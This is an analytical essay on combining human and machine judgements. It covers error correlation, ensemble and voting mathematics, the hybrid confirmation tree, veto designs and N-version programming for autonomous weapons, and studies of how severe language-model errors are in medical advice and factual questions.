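A second opinion can make a flag much more reliable when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If only one opinion is sought, a flagged patient has just a 6.5% chance of being ill, because healthy patients are so numerous that they receive most of the flags. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%. This increase depends on the doctor and the AI raising false alarms about different patients. If they always flagged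 the same people, the chance would stay at 6.5%.

### What shared errors do to an average

When judgements are numbers, such as how many civilians are in a building, the simplest way to combine them is to take the average. Take *k* equally good judges whose errors have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

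[*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²] / *k*² = σ²[1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)ρ]

The 1/*k* term shrinks as judges join, but the whole expression never falls below ρσ² for positive ρ. Another way to put this is to ask how many independent judges would do as well. Setting σ²/*n* equal to the expression above gives the effective number of judges:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth |
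|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9, an army gains almost nothing by adding a second judge or even a hundredth. It would do better to add one judge who errs differently. The formula applies to machines as well as people, so this judge could be a machine built another way, if its errors were different enough. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, however many there are.

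Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who studied ensembles of neural networks, published a related result in 1995. Their ambiguity decomposition holds for every single case and makes no assumption about independence. If judge *i* gives the estimate *f*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the weights add up to one, *F* is the weighted average and *y* is the truth, then

(*F* − *y*)² = Σ*w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − Σ*w*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)²

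The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the average estimate. Suppose that a building holds 20 civilians, and a machine estimates 16 while a person estimates 28. Their squared errors are 16 and 64, which average 40. Each estimate is 6 away from the average of 22, so the spread is 36. The squared error of the average estimate is therefore 40 − 36 = 4, which is lower than that of either individual estimate.

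Now suppose the person says 8. The joint estimate is 12, with a squared error of 64. This is still better than the average of their separate squared errors, 80, but much worse than the machine's 16. The decomposition guarantees only that the joint estimate does at least as well as its members do on average. It can beat the best member only if their errors offset one another.

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that voters err independently and are each right more than half the time. If three such voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

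Correlated errors can prevent this improvement altogether. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which one voter leads and each of the others copies the leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. If the others copy half the time, three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach only 82.4%. Adding more voters hardly helps, because when the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 40% of the time. A very large group is therefore almost always wrong when the leader is, and its accuracy falls back to 80%. In this example, a growing group approaches certainty only if the followers copy less than 37.5% of the time.

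### How much weight a weaker judge deserves

A person and a machine are rarely equally good, so a plain average may be the wrong way to combine them. Let σₘ and σₚ be the standard deviations of the machine's and the person's errors, and give the person a weight of *w* and the machine the rest. The variance of the combined estimate is

*V* = (1 − *w*)²σₘ² + *w*²σₚ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσₘσₚ

At *w* = 0, where the person has no say, the slope of this expression is 2ρσₘσₚ − 2σₘ². A little weight on the person improves the estimate only if that slope is negative, which requires

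ρ < σₘ/σₚ

The best weight comes from setting the slope to zero:

*w* = (σₘ² − ρσₘσₚ) / (σₘ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₘσₚ)

Suppose that the machine's typical error is 1, the person's is 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. The best weight for the person's estimate is then 0.7/2.65, or about 26%. Although the person is less accurate, including their estimate at this weight reduces the error variance from the machine's 1 to about 0.82, a drop of nearly a fifth. The table compares the best weight with two cruder ways of combining the same estimates.

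| Error correlation | Person's best weight | Variance with the best weight | Variance if someone wrongly assumes independence | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.34 |

A correlation of 0.7 is above 1/1.5, or 0.67, so the person adds nothing to an average. The formula gives the person a small negative weight, but using it would reduce the variance by only 0.2%.

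Amin and colleagues model each judge's estimate as the average of a set of clues, some of which both judges may have. In that model, the correlation stays below σₘ/σₚ as long as the person has at least one clue that the machine doesn't. The person fails this test if the machine already has all his clues or, outside the model, if he adds his own mistakes to the information they share. An officer who knows that a warehouse became a clinic last week may therefore deserve some weight even if he is poor at reading images.

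The weights also show how easily a combination goes wrong. People often treat a second opinion as independent when it rests on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. Psychologists call this correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues calculate how this neglect affects a person who combines a machine's estimate with his own. The machine always improves his estimate if he already knows less than half of its evidence, but a weak machine makes his estimate worse if he knows more than half.

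It is harder for the pair to beat the machine too. The figures below apply when the person's evidence is exactly as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, and precision is one divided by the variance of a judge's error. If the person already has 45% of the machine's evidence, the pair beats both members until the machine is about 1.55 times as precise as the person. If he has two thirds of it, the pair beats both only while the machine is between 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as he is. If he has more than three quarters of it, the pair never beats both.

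In this model, a person who weighed the evidence perfectly would always improve on the machine's accuracy, so a machine can become too accurate to benefit from human help only because people misuse its advice. A possible remedy is for the person to record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Software can then combine the two if it has data on how their errors are related.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

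Berger and colleagues propose a rule that needs no weights. One person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves every final answer. When the people are right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

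The terms cover a first person and a machine who are both right, two people who rightly overrule the machine, and a second person who rightly sides with the machine against the first. With 95% for the people and 98% for the machine, the result is the 99.6% of the majority vote described earlier, but the second person has to work on only 6.8% of cases. A little algebra shows that the tree beats the machine if

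*m* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²)

Two people who are each right 80% of the time could thus improve any machine that is right less than 94.1% of the time.

These figures depend heavily on how often the deciders make the same mistakes. Suppose the two people's answers have a kappa of 0.5, meaning they agree well beyond chance, and the first person and the machine have a kappa of 0.3. Under the copying model, the tree's accuracy drops from 99.6% to 96.8%, below the machine's own 98%. It drops because the second person is now often wrong when the first is, and together they overrule the machine when it is right.

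Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing records of human and machine decisions. They simulated teams by combining answers that people had given separately, and compared the tree with a majority vote of three people.

| Task | People | Cases | Gain over three people, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 157 dermatologists | 100 | 10.4 |
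| Skin cancer, other photographs | 145 dermatologists | 100 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | 54 | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant will be arrested again | 400 online participants | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 online participants | 52 | 10.4 |
| World events, ForecastBench | 500 online participants | 422 | 4.5 |

The tree also used 28 to 44% fewer human decisions than the majority vote, and it beat groups of up to 15 people in every task. The machines ranged from image-recognition networks to a simple formula that predicted arrests from age and earlier crimes.

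But the tree was less accurate than the machine alone in all six tasks, even in the arrest task, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. The model predicts this result, given the accuracies and correlations in the data. The study strongly supports adding a machine to a group of people, but its results on average accuracy give only weak support for adding people to a machine.

The people in four of the tasks were members of the public. Experts might do better, although the dermatologists also failed to improve on their machine. These accuracy figures can't show whether the people prevented the worst errors while adding milder ones.

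### How much a team can gain

Three theoretical papers look for limits that hold for many ways of combining judgements. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the boldest claim, in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* They argue that when the correlation between two members' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence into one answer can beat the better member, because the two then disagree mostly on cases where both are guessing. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2% over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

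Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide to its errors than the other's. They rose from 2.1% in the third of pairs with the smallest difference to 5.8% in the third with the largest. So an overconfident machine may be a worse partner than a slightly less accurate one that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

The exact threshold is less reliable. Guo and colleagues write that two deciders who are each 80% accurate need an error correlation below 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2 for that case, and no correlation can exceed 1. The formula is meant for deciders who are close to guessing, and the paper leaves the full derivation for more accurate ones to an extended version. The experiment supports the general claim that pairs with less similar errors gain more, but it doesn't give an army a threshold for testing its own teams.

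Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask a more practical question. A person using a machine for a new task seldom knows how good it is. When can he be sure that using it will beat his own unaided judgement? If he knew exactly how both sets of errors behaved, any new information would help. Without that knowledge, in their basic model, he needs

γ < δ × *v*

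Here γ is the largest covariance between the two judges' errors that he considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the machine's output and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in his own judgement that is noise. If a fifth of that variation is noise and δ is 0.5, the covariance between the errors can be at most just under 0.1. A better judge has a smaller *v*, so a skilled officer can safely rely on an unfamiliar machine only if he is confident that they share almost no errors.

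Errors that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated always satisfy the condition, provided the machine's output tracks the truth at all. In the forecasts that Byun and Wilder examined, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, and instructing the model to reason differently made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts. Their condition concerns improving on the person, so a combination can meet it and still be worse than the machine alone.

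Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a broader negative result. They assume that every decider is calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging, majority vote or following the most confident decider, will in some situations do worse than the least accurate decider, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

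The reason is that calibration describes a decider's record over all cases and is weak evidence of its record on the cases where someone else disagrees. A machine may be right about 95% of the objects that it rates as 95% likely to be hostile and wrong about most of the few that a person disputes. In another setting the person may be wrong about most of the disputed objects, and a rule that uses only the two probabilities can't distinguish the two settings. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise, but it does mean that an army can't justify combining a person and a machine by citing their separate test scores. It needs records of both on the same cases.

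Peng and colleagues identify one exception. If a decider is completely certain, and its certainty is never mistaken, following it can do no harm. They suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. With a weapon, a person could block a strike on a marked hospital but otherwise let the machine's choice stand. People are sometimes certain and wrong, so the guarantee won't fully hold in practice.

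### When the error is enormous

Variance and average accuracy describe how a combination of deciders performs over all cases. The combining rule that reduces variance the most can do little to reduce the risk of rare catastrophic errors.

Suppose a building holds 40 civilians, a faulty sensor makes the machine report none, and a person estimates 43. With the weights worked out above, 74% for the machine and 26% for the person, the combined estimate is 11. If the commander's limit is 15, the strike goes ahead. The weights were right for ordinary errors, but here they left almost three quarters of the machine's error in the combined estimate.

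A median is less affected by such an error than a mean. If a second person estimates 38, the mean of 0, 38 and 43 is 27, while the median, the middle value, is 38. The median does not depend on how far off the machine's answer is. In ordinary cases, however, the median of three judges with independent, normally distributed errors has about 35% more variance than their mean.

The median of three judges' answers fails when two of them make wild errors in the same case. If each judge makes a wild error in 1% of cases, independently of the others, at least two do so in only about 0.03% of cases. The mean is shifted by at least a third of a wild error in about 3% of cases. But if one shared fault causes all the wild errors, the median is wildly wrong in 1% of cases, just like a single judge.

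Two judges can make the same catastrophic errors even if the overall correlation between their errors is low. For example, two judges might have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000, while in the remaining case the same false report gives both an error of 10. Their error correlation is only about 0.09. By the formulas above, combining them would look worthwhile, even though their catastrophic errors always coincide. Protecting against rare catastrophes requires knowing whether the large errors coincide, which a correlation over all cases can't show.

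With a veto, unlike either kind of average, one decider proposes an action and another can block it, as when a human must approve each strike. An independent reviewer who blocks 80% of wrong proposals lets 20 of every 100 through, while a reviewer who sees the same false data as the machine and blocks only 20% lets 80 through.

Both reviewers will also block some correct proposals. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 proposals to strike, 900 of them correct, and either reviewer blocks 10% of the correct ones. For comparison, the table also includes the confirmation tree, with two independent people who each object to 80% of wrong proposals and 10% of correct ones.

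| Arrangement | Wrong strikes | Right strikes blocked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Veto by an independent reviewer | 20 | 90 | 89.0% |
| Veto by a reviewer who sees the same false data | 80 | 90 | 83.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 36 | 9 | 95.5% |

The independent reviewer prevents 80 of the 100 wrong strikes but causes 90 missed targets. This lowers average accuracy from 90% to 89%, so an army that judged him by accuracy would remove him. Keeping him still reduces expected harm if a wrong strike is more than 1.125 times as bad as a missed target. The reviewer who sees the same false data prevents only 20 wrong strikes and also causes 90 missed targets, so keeping him reduces expected harm only if a wrong strike is more than 4.5 times as bad.

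The tree has the best accuracy in the table but lets through more wrong strikes than the independent veto. Two people must both object to block a proposal, so each wrong proposal has two chances to be approved. The veto becomes the better choice when a wrong strike is more than about five times as bad as a missed target. That may be true for a drone searching a town, but it is less likely for a ship under missile attack, where a missed target can kill the crew and there may be no time for even one reviewer.

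Berger and colleagues point out that a designer can move the tree towards either kind of error by changing how readily the machine approves. If the machine never approves, both people must approve before anything happens, which is the strictest veto the tree allows.

All these gains depend on what the reviewers can see. If both people in the tree look at the same false data and each objects to only 20% of the wrong proposals, the tree stops about 4 of the 100, even if they otherwise judge independently. An officer who checks a strike on a screen fed by the machine's sensor will tend to be misled by that sensor's errors, however skilled he is. A radio call to troops near the target, or a second kind of sensor, would give him a chance to notice what the machine missed.

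## The case for making the machine safer instead of adding a person

Supporters of the fourth view would prefer to have a second sensor feed a second machine instead of an officer. They regard a dangerous tail as a fault that engineers can reduce, and a person as a slow, expensive and unreliable remedy. If a machine makes ten decisions a second and its supervisor needs five minutes to notice a failure, the machine will make 3,000 wrong decisions in that time. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, a bad run would then cause 3,350 units of harm. An automatic halt after 50 decisions would limit the harm to about 548 units. Both totals assume that people take over the remaining decisions.

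In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, describes how the Pentagon tries to build safety into weapons from the start. The organisation that wants a weapon must first judge whether its risks outweigh its benefits. The weapon must then pass a joint safety review, and it can lose its approval if it misses a safety threshold. Hall also asks for fail-safes that make failures less likely and less severe. But he gives no failure rates, and he still wants commanders to control the use of force, so he treats engineering as an addition to human judgement.

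Finding and fixing faults before use is the obvious engineering remedy, but it has diminishing returns. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that faults that cause frequent failures show up early in testing, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In a large set of problem reports on IBM systems, a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. An army with 5,000 copies of the same software would meet each such fault about once a year. Engineers therefore also need safeguards against faults they haven't found.

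### Capping the damage

Suppose Scharre's twenty drones, with six missiles each, have a 1% chance on each mission of a software fault that makes every strike wrong, and otherwise fire all their missiles correctly. In the row on updates, the update introduces the fault.

| Safeguard | Chance of any wrong strikes | Most wrong strikes | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 120 | 1.2 |
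| Each drone may strike only twice per mission | 1% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Ten drones run one program and ten run another | 1.99% | 60, or 120 in one mission out of 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Two drones get a software update before the rest | 1% | 12, if they reveal the fault | 0.12 |
| Every drone runs two programs, which must agree on each strike | 0.01% | 120 | 0.012 |

The limit of two strikes cuts the worst case by two thirds but doesn't make each strike more accurate. On average, one strike in a hundred is still wrong, and the drones hit two thirds fewer real targets. Limits on area and time work similarly. A drone that may search only one valley for an hour can reach fewer civilian radars than one that searches a whole province for a day, whatever is wrong with its software.

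Splitting the fleet between two programs doesn't reduce expected harm, and it nearly doubles the chance that something goes wrong. Its only benefit is that it makes it a hundred times less likely that all 120 missiles go to wrong targets. The second program may therefore be worth paying for, but only to an army that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Staggered updates help only if the fault appears before the other drones get the new software. The F-22s' fault appeared only when they crossed the date line, so a trial group that never crossed it would not have exposed the fault. Staggering also doesn't help if the fault was in the original version.

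### Halting and abstaining

An automatic halt stops the machine when its behaviour departs from what its designers expect. Suppose that a weapon normally chooses to strike one object in ten, and that its decisions are independent. The chance of six strike decisions in a row at some point in 10,000 decisions would then be only about 0.9%. A rule that halts the weapon at the sixth would rarely interrupt a weapon that was working properly, and it would quickly stop one that had begun to strike everything. But the rule wouldn't catch a fault that made the weapon strike the wrong tenth of objects, and it would halt the weapon during a real mass attack, when its owners most needed it.

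Some systems have a separate program that keeps the main program's commands within safe limits. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the value of this separate program depends on how often it fails at the same time as the main one.

A machine can also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose the machine in the earlier example declines the tenth of cases where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 120 of its usual 200 errors. Its own errors in a usual run then drop to 80. The bad run hardly improves if the shared fault makes the machine wrong with high confidence, because it then doesn't abstain. So abstaining on low confidence mostly reduces ordinary errors, unless the machine can also detect cases unlike any in its training.

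Disagreement between two programs is another possible trigger. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both have a safe fallback, since the aircraft can land using backup procedures and a train can wait. A drone looking for targets can usually hold fire, but a ship under missile attack has no safe fallback.

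### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The last row of the table has the smallest expected harm, but its figures assume that the two programs fail independently. The underlying method is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares or counts their answers.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked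 reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

This rules out independence, but a second program could still have been very useful. The published counts imply that the average program failed on about 702 inputs per million, while the average pair failed together on about 13. A system that stopped whenever its two programs disagreed would therefore have let through at most 13 wrong results per million instead of 702. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on only about 0.4 inputs per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected the system to be over thirty times safer than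 it was.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Different training didn't prevent these shared faults, since every one that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in programs from both universities.

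Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already provided a model that explains this. Its key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it, is that inputs vary in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that people might write for the task that would fail on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

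chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently, and the second is the variance of difficulty. Independence holds only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that half of all programmers get it wrong, and that everyone gets the rest right. One program then fails on average on 500 inputs per million. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25 inputs per million, but they actually both fail on 250.

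The programmers in this model never communicate, so keeping teams apart can't remove the second term. Removing it would take methods with different weaknesses, so that inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Engineers often look for such differences in hardware, for instance by giving an aircraft instruments that measure altitude by different physical principles.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They kept 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents built on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

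Ron and colleagues then tried every possible majority vote of three programs:

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting removed the worst program's errors, which few other programs shared. But the groups that failed on any input failed on about 416 on average, nearly the maximum, which suggests that almost all of them failed because of one shared mistake. Voting therefore protects well against one very bad program but hardly at all against a mistake that most of the group makes.

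Experience outside the laboratory is encouraging but limited. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the aircraft and railway systems that used diverse programs, though they had too little data to tell how much the diversity had contributed. Engineers can't settle the question by testing either when they need extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently at such low rates.

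### Training models that fail on different cases

Machine-learning models can also fail together because they often learn from the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether engineers with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their motivating example is a person whom every bank rejects because the banks' models share an error. The same measure, how often all the models fail on the same case, suits a weapon that fires only if all its models agree, since it makes a wrong strike only when all of them are wrong.

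The simplest method is to give each model its own data. If one model errs on a given case with probability q, k models trained on separate random samples all err with probability qᵏ. For three models and a q of 5%, that probability is about 0.01%.

The paper's main result concerns models trained on the same data. Many training methods make random choices determined by a number called a seed. Cohen and colleagues consider replicable methods, in which the same seed gives the same answer on a given case for two different random datasets, except with a small probability ρ. This stability produces variety between models with different seeds, because if changing the data rarely changes the answer, most errors must come from the seed, and a new seed gives a new chance of being right.

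The proof imagines a table for one case, with a row for each seed and a column for each possible dataset, and marks each entry right or wrong:

1. If q is below one half, at most a share 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong, since otherwise the overall error would exceed q.
2. Replicability makes each row nearly uniform. For all but a share √ρ of the datasets, at most a share √ρ of the seeds depart from their row's usual answer.
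3. With any of those good datasets, a new seed therefore errs with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k new seeds all err with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the limit is 0.2ᵏ, or 0.8% for three models and 0.03% for five. But the guarantee may fail for up to a tenth of possible datasets, and an army can't tell whether its own is one of them. Reducing that tenth to a hundredth requires a ρ of 0.01%. This would take thousands of times as much data, because the amount needed grows at least roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues conclude that collecting separate data for each model is usually cheaper.

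They also prove that no method can make models err independently when they all lack the same information. Suppose one building in 1,000 is an unusual type of clinic. A random sample of 3,000 buildings has a 5% chance of containing no such clinics, and every model may then misjudge them, however many models there are. With 7,000 buildings, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

A shared starting point can cause the same problem. Developers often adapt several models from one large pretrained model. If one in ten pretrained models can't detect a type of camouflage, there is a 10% chance that three models adapted from the same one all miss it, compared with 0.1% if their starting points were trained separately. Measuring how similar today's models are would take experiments, and this paper contains none. Its results apply to yes-or-no decisions on cases from the same source as the training data, and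 cases in a new war may come from a different one.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Engineers design safeguards against failures they can imagine, but the worst failure may be one that nobody imagined. A rule that halts the machine when it behaves abnormally requires someone to define normal behaviour in advance. Comparing the outputs of two separately written programs won't expose a mistake in the requirement they share, because both programs will follow it. Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

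Supporters of engineering reply that people also miss what they weren't trained to expect, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. An officer who learned from the designers' manual may well share their blind spots, though how often reviewers catch a machine's rare errors has to be measured. This reply weakens the case for adding a person, but it doesn't show that engineering is enough, because an officer may still have information the machine lacks.

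Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies here too. Suppose that automatic safeguards stop 95% of shared faults and a supervisor working alone would stop half of them. If the two miss faults independently, 2.5% get through, but if the supervisor notices only familiar faults that the safeguards already stop, 5% get through and he adds expense without making the system safer.

The objection applies less to the caps, because a drone that carries only two missiles can't make a third wrong strike, even if nobody foresaw the fault. But someone still has to judge in advance how much harm two missiles can do.

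## Are machine errors rarer but more severe?

Much of the worry about handing decisions to machines rests on the idea that they err less often than people, but worse. "Worse" could mean that a machine's typical error is more severe than a person's, or that the machine makes more severe errors in total. The two are related:

P(severe error) = P(error) × P(severe | error)

Suppose people err in 5% of decisions and a machine errs in 2%. The machine makes severe errors more often than people only if its errors are more than 2.5 times as likely to be severe. If 10% of its errors are severe, compared with 5% of people's, its errors are twice as likely to be severe, but it still makes severe errors in fewer decisions (0.2% compared with 0.25%). A full test therefore needs the error rate and the share of errors that are severe for both people and machines, on comparable cases.

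### Severe errors in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded the severity of errors with unusual care. It tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The first version appeared in December 2025, and an expanded one followed in 2026.

Eight models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, to build the grading list. Doctors condensed these to 4,249 actions, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 means omitting the action would cause severe harm, and a 1 means taking it would cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 actions of uncertain value. In the 2026 version, an action counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.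 An AI grader compares each model's written advice with the list. It agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another.

Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases in the 2026 version contained at least one severe error. In the first version, which tested older models, the range was about 9% to 22%.

Most severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions made up half of all harmful errors in the first version and 76.6% of the severe ones, and their share was above 80% in the 2026 version. Other errors were harmful actions. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted so badly to an infusion that her skin turned blue, and her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with protective drugs.

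Wu and colleagues also scored a "do nothing" answer, which reassures the patient and recommends no tests or treatment. It contained a severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. A patient who needs advice and gets none may therefore be worse off than one who gets advice from a mediocre model.

This limits what an army can learn from the results. Patients are often already ill, so doing nothing can be dangerous, whereas a drone can usually hold fire. The error people fear most from a drone is a strike on the wrong target, and a test in which most severe errors are omissions is a poor guide to how often a machine would make that error.

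### How the doctors did

In the first version, ten internists answered 30 of the same cases without AI. On a safety score that weights errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The 9.7-point gap may be slightly too large, because the best of 31 models probably owes some of its lead to luck.

The 2026 version added a randomised comparison with 101 doctors. Each answered two cases with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, in an order that varied between doctors. Access to AI significantly improved their plans, although many doctors made little use of it. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did alone.

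Wu and colleagues graded the doctors on the same severity scale as the models, but they report the result only as a combined score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall (R) is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, so missing one action in the severe class lowers R as much as missing three in the moderate class. F1, which combines P and R, can be the same for frequent moderate errors and rare severe ones, as can Rabanser and colleagues' safety score. Wu and colleagues don't report the share of cases in which doctors made a severe error, which we would need to tell whether machine errors are rarer but worse.

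The grading may also be unfair to doctors who write short notes for colleagues, because it often counts an action as missing when a plan only implies it.

A fixed list of actions can also miss the strangest errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in otherwise good medical answers and graded both versions with the lists from three other medical tests. The scores often stayed the same, in one example even when a dose was wrong by a factor of 100. The lists worked best when they covered the specific fact that was wrong, and less well for errors their writers hadn't anticipated.

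NOHARM, which Farrow and colleagues didn't examine, has a similar weakness. It scores only the recommendations that match an action on its list, and it gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose. Taken literally, that rule would give half credit for a hundredfold overdose. The true rate of severe errors could therefore be higher than the published rate for both models and doctors.

NOHARM shows that a model's general ability is only a partial guide to its safety. In the first version, the models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with their scores on a test of advanced science questions, which accounts for 37% of the variation in safety. Their scores on a standard test of medical knowledge had no significant correlation with safety.

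### Equal error rates, unequal severity

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 language models to compare models that err equally often. AI judges scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented but stated with confidence). Wang tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none of the leading commercial systems. No people answered the questions, so the results can't show whether machine errors are more severe than human ones.

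Wang borrows a measure from the study of earthquakes, where small tremors are common and large ones rare. If *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, then

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

The slope *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. With a slope of 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer, so a model with 1,000 errors of severity 1 or more has ten of severity 3 or more. With a slope of 0.5, it has 100. Wang estimates the slope from the average severity of the errors above a cut-off:

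*b* = 0.434 / (average severity − cut-off + 0.25)

The 0.434 converts from natural logarithms to base 10, and the 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps. For example, if errors with a severity of 2.5 or more average 2.75, the slope is 0.87.

Among the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang counts 85 whose error rates are within five percentage points of each other but whose slopes clearly differ, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. That count uses scores based on human ratings. With the AI judges' scores it falls to 31. Wang's leading example is a pair with almost identical error rates:

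| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Slope | 0.655 | 1.122 |
| Errors of severity 2.5 or more, per million questions | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Errors of severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Errors of severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek did not make severe errors more often than Ministral, even though its lower slope implies a heavier tail. Comparing the slopes is misleading because Wang uses a different cut-off for each model. In the results for all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek's slope is based on errors of 0.5 or more, and Ministral's only on errors of 2.5 or more. Between 2.5 and 3.5, where both can be compared, the counts fall by a factor of 22 for DeepSeek and 24 for Ministral, so their tails have nearly the same shape.

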